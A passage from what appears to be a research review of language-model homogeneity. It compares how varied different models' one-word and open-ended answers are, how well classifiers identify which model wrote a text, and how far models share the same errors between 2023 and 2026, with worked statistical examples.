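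Microsoft's Phi-4 was the most unusual model, at 5.3 bits, and Claude Opus 4.5 the most conventional, at 1.0. GPT-6 Astra scored 1.4 and Claude Opus 5.5 about the same. The averages for leading American developers and for Chinese ones were nearly identical, at 1.54 and 1.59. Reasoning made a larger difference than the developer's country. The 25 models that let users switch reasoning off were more conventional with it on, averaging 1.54 bits compared with 2.10 with it off.

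The census also has a human baseline for 20 categories. In an earlier psychology study, American students had listed as many examples of each category as they could, and Parikh used the first example each student gave. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69 percent of the models' answers, compared with 36 percent of the students'. Only 31 percent of students named oak as their first tree.

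People gave one answer each while models gave eight, so Parikh also counted one vote per model in the 14 categories with full human data. The gap remained, at 75 percent for models and 34 percent for people. The two groups shared a favourite in only five of the 14 categories, which suggests that models do more than exaggerate human favourites. Countries were the main exception to the pattern. Two-thirds of the students named the United States, where they lived, while the models named it twice in 820 answers.

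This comparison is the clearest evidence so far that language models as a group are less varied than people, at least on this narrow task. It is not a matched experiment, because the students listed examples instead of choosing just one, and they answered around 2004.

Choosing a typical tree is not creative writing, and a user who asks for one may be happy with an oak. The one-word limit seems to matter little for categories with a strong favourite. When Parikh removed it, oak still came first in 95 percent of the replies. Names were an exception, as Vincent van Gogh replaced Picasso as the most common choice of painter.

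Asking for something unusual only partly increased variety, because such a prompt can move models from their usual answer to the same new one. In an earlier round with 44 models, "Name an unusual fruit" produced 12 different fruits, compared with 4 for the plain request, but 44 percent of the answers were durian.

### Identifying the author

Despite these similarities, software can usually identify which model wrote a text. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. On texts it had not seen, it was right 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Much of the difference was in word choice. The patterns remained even when another model rewrote, translated or summarised the texts, so part of the difference was probably in the content.

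Much shorter answers can also identify a model if there are enough of them. Parikh cites Bruckner's *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which identifies models from their single-token answers to trivial prompts and recovers known model families. The census similarly found that related models tend to share rare answers. Of the 93 models with relatives in the study, 56 shared the largest number of unusual answers with a relative, compared with about 43 expected from the models' general tendency to give unusual answers.

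Models can write very similarly and still be easy to tell apart, because a classifier can combine many small differences. Suppose a writing habit appears in 60 percent of model A's answers and 40 percent of model B's. Guessing which model wrote an answer from that habit alone would be right 60 percent of the time. With 25 such habits, all independent, choosing the model that most of them point to would be right about 85 percent of the time, and with 101 habits about 98 percent. A few paragraphs contain hundreds of choices of word, punctuation and layout. These choices are not fully independent, but some habits differ between models by much more than 60 to 40.

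A similarity score measures how close two texts are overall. If two models both compare time to a river, their texts can get a high score even if one model always begins with "Certainly!" and the other adds a heading. A classifier can tell the models apart using only the opening word and the heading.

High accuracy in identifying which model wrote a text is therefore weak evidence that models' ideas vary. Someone who asks three assistants for a metaphor may get three recognisably different texts that all use the image of a river. Similar content does not imply similar mistakes either, since Tieman and Markou found that closeness in meaning hardly predicted shared errors.

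## Whether outputs became more alike over time

Between 2023 and 2026, open-ended answers from different developers' models became somewhat more similar in overall meaning. However, they became less alike on most finer measures of content, wording and convention. No published study seems to have tracked language models' shared errors by release date.

### Two comparisons of open-ended answers

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, tested 68 models from 12 developers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model answered the 100 everyday requests from the main Hivemind experiment once. It also took the Alternate Uses Task, a creativity test that asks for unusual uses of common objects such as a shoe or a hammer. The researchers sorted the 27 months in which the models came out into nine consecutive groups of three. Within each group, they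 measured the embedding distance (1 minus the similarity) between answers from different developers' models to the same prompt.

The average distance on the creativity test fell from about 0.50 in the oldest group to below 0.40 in the newest. On everyday requests it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32, and most of that decline occurred from 2025 onwards. To stop developers with many models from dominating the results, Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per developer in each group. The fitted line sloped downwards every time on both tests.

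Qiu and colleagues compared the 2024, 2025 and 2026 releases of their five open model families. Embedding distance between the families fell by 10 percent, but the models moved apart on 14 of the 21 measures, out of 25, that changed by a statistically significant amount. Over the same period, each model's own answers became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed.

| Measure | Change in distance between models, 2024 to 2026 |
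|---|---|
| Use of lists | −39.8% |
| Embeddings | −10.0% |
| Shared word sequences | +1.2% |
| Sentence-level meaning | +9.6% |
| Length | +31.5% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +78.0% |
| Stock opening | +85.1% |
| Stock closing | +169.0% |

The two studies differ in most other respects.

| | Study of 68 models | Study of 15 models |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | About half open, half closed | All open, mostly 7 to 14 billion parameters |
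| Developers | Whichever of the 12 released a model in that period | The same five every year |
| Prompts | 100 everyday requests and 10 objects | 279 everyday requests, without instructions about style |
| Answers per prompt | 1 | At least 30 |
| Measures | Embeddings only | 25, including embeddings |

### How both results can hold

The studies agree on embedding distance, the only measure they both used. They used different embedding models and largely different language models, so a modest convergence in overall meaning is fairly believable. But both took their everyday requests from the same collection, so the finding may not extend to other kinds of request.

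Embeddings can miss differences in detail, so two answers can get closer by this measure while their specific points diverge. For example, if one model gives three pieces of advice and another gives the same three plus ten more, their embeddings may be close, but the extra ten will have only poor matches in the sentence-level comparison. Differences in length between models grew by about a third, so part of the sentence-level divergence may come from some models writing more.

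Greater repetition can also lower the distance between models. If all the vectors have length 1 and the answers are independent draws, the average distance between models A and B splits into two parts:

distance between A and B = |*m*_A − *m*_B|²/2 + (distance within A + distance within B)/2

Here *m*_A and *m*_B are the average vectors of each model's answers to a prompt, and the distance within a model is the average distance between two of its own answers. Qiu and colleagues compared 18 models and found a distance of 0.176 between models and 0.101 within them. More than half of the distance between two models' answers was therefore variation that also occurs among a single model's answers.

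Suppose the distance within models falls from 0.12 to 0.10 while their average vectors do not change and contribute 0.07. The distance between models then falls from 0.19 to 0.17, or about 10 percent, even though their typical answers are no closer than before. This is as large as the drop that Qiu and colleagues found, so greater similarity among each model's own answers could explain some or all of it. Patel and colleagues cannot separate the distance within models from the distance between their average vectors, because they collected only one answer per prompt. They acknowledge that several answers per prompt would give a fuller picture.

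A user who asks two models the same question once will get more similar answers whatever the cause. The cause matters, though, for deciding whether developers are imitating one another.

The evidence that models moved apart has its own weaknesses. Five families make only ten pairs a year, so a single company can change the average a lot. If one family starts ending every answer with an offer of further help and the other four never do, the average distance on stock closings jumps from 0 to 0.4. The margins of error don't reflect this sensitivity, because Qiu and colleagues calculated them by resampling the prompts and not the models. The 21 measures behind the count of 14 out of 21 also aren't independent, since several overlap, such as whether an answer uses lists and how many list items it has.

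Neither study isolates the effect of time. Qiu and colleagues chose models of the closest sizes available and switched off reasoning where they could, but size and architecture still varied. Their 2026 OLMo model, for example, had not gone through the final reinforcement learning stage, because Ai2 had not released a version that had. Patel and colleagues did not check whether model size or answer length explains the decline. Their set of developers also changed as companies entered the market, and the oldest groups, which had few members, had the most influence on the fitted lines.

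The larger decline on the creativity test warrants particular caution. Patel and colleagues turned each model's whole list of uses into a single vector, so changes in the length or layout of the lists could have contributed to the decline. They did not test whether individual ideas became more common across models.

### Single words and important sentences

The evidence from one-word answers is mixed. Parikh measured, in bits, how unusual each model's answers were compared with those of the other models in the census, and tracked these scores from release to release within the model lines of six major developers.

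| Model line | Earlier release | Later release |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.11 (2.5 Pro) | 1.13 (3.6 Flash) |
| GPT | 2.06 (GPT-3.5) | 1.24 (GPT-6.1 Sol) |
| Grok | 1.82 (Grok 4.20) | 1.17 (Grok 4.5) |
| Qwen | 1.98 (Qwen2.5-72B) | 1.20 to 1.57 (Qwen 3 releases) |
| Claude | 2.29 (Claude 3 Haiku) | 1.00 (Opus 4.5), then 1.98 (Sonnet 5.5) |

The first four model lines became more conventional. Claude did too, up to Opus 4.5, but some later Claude models became less conventional again. DeepSeek's models moved in both directions. Across 58 models, the rank correlation between release order and unusualness within a line was −0.27. Parikh found no general trend after accounting for a model's tier (whether it is a developer's flagship or a smaller, faster version). The Gemini row compares a Pro model with a Flash one, so its change may partly reflect tier.

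Parikh's score also compares each model with the whole set instead of with models of its own time. If the 2023 models had agreed on maple as their favourite tree as strongly as the 2026 models agreed on oak, the 2023 models would still look unusual in a set of mostly recent models. A direct test of convergence would calculate agreement separately for each year's models.

Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, found more agreement between 2026 models than between 2024 models. They asked 18 models from 11 companies to rank the sentences of 120 web documents by importance, and kept each model's top fifth. For each pair of models, they counted the shared sentences, subtracted the overlap expected from the sentences' positions and lengths, and divided by the number chosen. The result was 0.056 for pairs of 2024 models, 0.178 for pairs of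 2026 models, and 0.040 for pairs of people who had highlighted the same documents for their own purposes. On a typical document, where each model chose 14 sentences, this means about 0.8 extra shared sentences for the 2024 models and 2.5 for the 2026 models.

The threefold increase may not be due to time. Four of the five 2024 models were open and none was a leading model, whereas five of the six 2026 models were closed and three were leading models. Nakayashiki and Watanabe say they cannot separate the effect of recency from the effects of these differences. Agreement also rose among open models alone and among leading models alone, but those comparisons involved at most ten pairs each. They later tested GPT-5.5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, which came out within a few months. They had predicted that newer versions would agree more with GPT-5.4, but found no such pattern.

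Greater consistency probably explains part of the rise here as well. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, agreed with its own second attempt at only 0.101, while GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, reached 0.272. As a share of this self-agreement, agreement between models rose from about 55 to 65 percent, far less than the threefold rise before adjustment. The adjustment uses only one model per year, but it shows how much the older models' inconsistency could matter.

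### Shared errors: a trend with time or with accuracy?

Kim and colleagues conclude that models' errors are converging as performance increases, and Goel and colleagues warn of correlated failures if the trend continues. Both groups compare models by accuracy rather than by age.

Newer models tend to be more accurate. *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge with six options per question, reports 33.3 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 60.3 percent for GPT-5.4. The trend is weaker among open models. When two models both miss a question, they therefore plausibly give the same wrong answer more often than they used to, but a rise in the average rate of such errors could have two different causes.

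Suppose ten models come out in 2024, eight weak and two strong, and ten more in 2026, two weak and eight strong. Suppose also that how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong depends only on their accuracy, and that this relationship never changes.

| Pair | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Pairs in 2024 | Pairs in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both weak | 50% | 28 | 1 |
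| One weak, one strong | 55% | 16 | 16 |
| Both strong | 70% | 1 | 28 |
| Average of all pairs | | 52% | 64% |

Average agreement rises by 12 percentage points only because there are more strong models. Two models at a given level of accuracy are no more alike in 2026 than in 2024. If agreement between two weak models had risen from 50 to 60 percent, that would point to another change, such as in how much training data or distillation the models shared.

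The total number of shared wrong answers can fall at the same time. Suppose weak models miss half of all questions and strong ones miss a fifth, and that whether one model misses a question is independent of whether another does. Two weak models then both fail on 25 percent of questions, and if they give the same wrong answer in half of those cases, they share a wrong answer on 12.5 percent of all questions. Two strong models both fail on only 4 percent, and if their wrong answers match in 70 percent of those cases, they share a wrong answer on 2.8 percent. The strong models share fewer wrong answers overall, but when both fail, comparing their answers would reveal the mistake less often.

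Separating time from accuracy would take a regression on pairs of models from the same period:

agreement = α + β × release date + γ × accuracy of both models + δ × same developer

β is the change over time for models of equal accuracy. Estimating it requires newer models that are no more accurate than some older ones. Small recent models can fill that role, provided that the analysis also accounts for size.

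Much of the data needed to test this already exists. Goel and colleagues used 130 models' public answers to individual questions, so anyone could add the models' release dates and regress similarity on them. But their paper dates from February 2025, so those answers don't cover models released since then.

A positive β would still need careful interpretation. Newer models are more likely to have seen an old benchmark's questions during training, so they could reproduce the same errors from its answer key. Testing all the models on newly written questions would remove this problem. Some small recent models may also have learned from the outputs of larger ones, but that is one of the causes of similarity that such a study is meant to detect.

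### Score gaps between developers

Leading developers' models can have nearly equal scores without being alike. Stanford's *AI Index 2026* reports that four companies were within 25 Elo points of one another in March 2026. Such ratings come from people choosing the better of two models' answers. A model that is *d* points ahead should win with probability:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A 25-point lead gives the higher-rated model an expected win rate of 53.6 percent, so people had almost no overall preference between the first and fourth companies' models. This doesn't show that the models gave similar answers, because people might like two very different answers equally or prefer each model on different requests. A single month's ratings also can't show whether the gap had narrowed.

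Rankings from autumn 2026 show a near tie at the top and a larger gap further down. The research group Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. Six days later it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied that score. On Artificial Analysis's index, Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November and Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44. These indexes use different scales from the March Elo ratings, so comparing them can't show whether the gaps have grown or shrunk since then.

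Narrower gaps in accuracy allow greater overlap in errors. If one model gets 90 of 100 questions right and another gets 70, at least one of them misses 30 or more questions, but both can miss at most 10 of the same ones. If the second model improves to 90, they could share all their errors, but need not share any.

### What is known about 2020 to 2022

There is very little evidence on language models before 2023. Few organisations had a model comparable to GPT-3, and the earliest model that Patel and colleagues tested came out in March 2023. The closest substitute is data on narrower commercial services that classified text, speech or images. *HAPI* (2022) collected about 1.76 million of their predictions from 2020 to 2022.

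In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) used these records to check how often three competing services failed on the same item. The table shows three of their eleven datasets, with the rate of shared failures expected if the services' errors were independent.

| Task | Error rates of the three services | All wrong, if independent | All wrong, observed |
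|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative text (WAIMAI) | 11%, 15%, 18% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Emotions in faces (FER+) | 16%, 32%, 32% | 1.6% | 6.6% |

Shared failures were thus common among competing AI systems before chatbots. Toups and colleagues calculate that differences in item difficulty alone would explain the overlap only if about a quarter of the items were about 3.5 times as hard as average. They could not test whether shared data or components were responsible, because the companies disclosed too little.

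When a service improved from one year to the next, on average only 10 percent of its newly correct answers were on items that both competitors had got wrong, although such items made up 27 percent of its earlier errors. Amazon's service, for example, corrected 78 shared failures on WAIMAI between 2020 and 2021, but got another 78 items wrong that both competitors also missed.

This pattern can make the remaining errors overlap more even if no company copies another. Suppose a service makes 100 errors, 27 of which both competitors also make. It corrects 20 of them, including 2 of the shared ones, and makes no new errors. That leaves 80 errors, 25 of them shared, so the shared proportion rises from 27 to 31 percent. Whether language models improve in the same way is unknown, since these services did much narrower tasks.

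Researchers could still fill part of the gap by retesting old models. Anyone can run open models from 2022, such as OPT and BLOOM, whose weights have not changed. Closed models are available only while someone offers access. Parikh could still query GPT-3.5 in 2026, but has Claude 3 Haiku's answers for only the original 31 of the 96 categories. Most such gaps arose because models left the catalogue before Parikh added the other categories. Researchers have to rely on saved answers for models that are no longer available.

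Many early models were base models, which are hard to compare fairly with today's assistants. Qiu and colleagues had to put three worked examples before each request to get usable answers from two newer base models. They still discarded 9 to 24 percent of the answers, compared with less than 4 percent for most post-trained models. Incoherent answers would make the older models look more varied than they were. Researchers could avoid this problem by using multiple-choice questions and comparing the probabilities each model gives to the options.

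Question difficulty is a further obstacle. A 2022 model would mostly guess on questions hard enough for 2026 models to get wrong, and the newest models would make hardly any errors on questions that suit a 2022 model. One solution is to give models from 2020 to 2023 an easier set and models from 2023 to 2026 a harder one, with the 2023 models taking both so that the results can be linked.

Retesting old models can't add developers that didn't exist at the time. If usable models from only four organisations survive from 2022, they form six pairs, and one unusual model is in three of the six.
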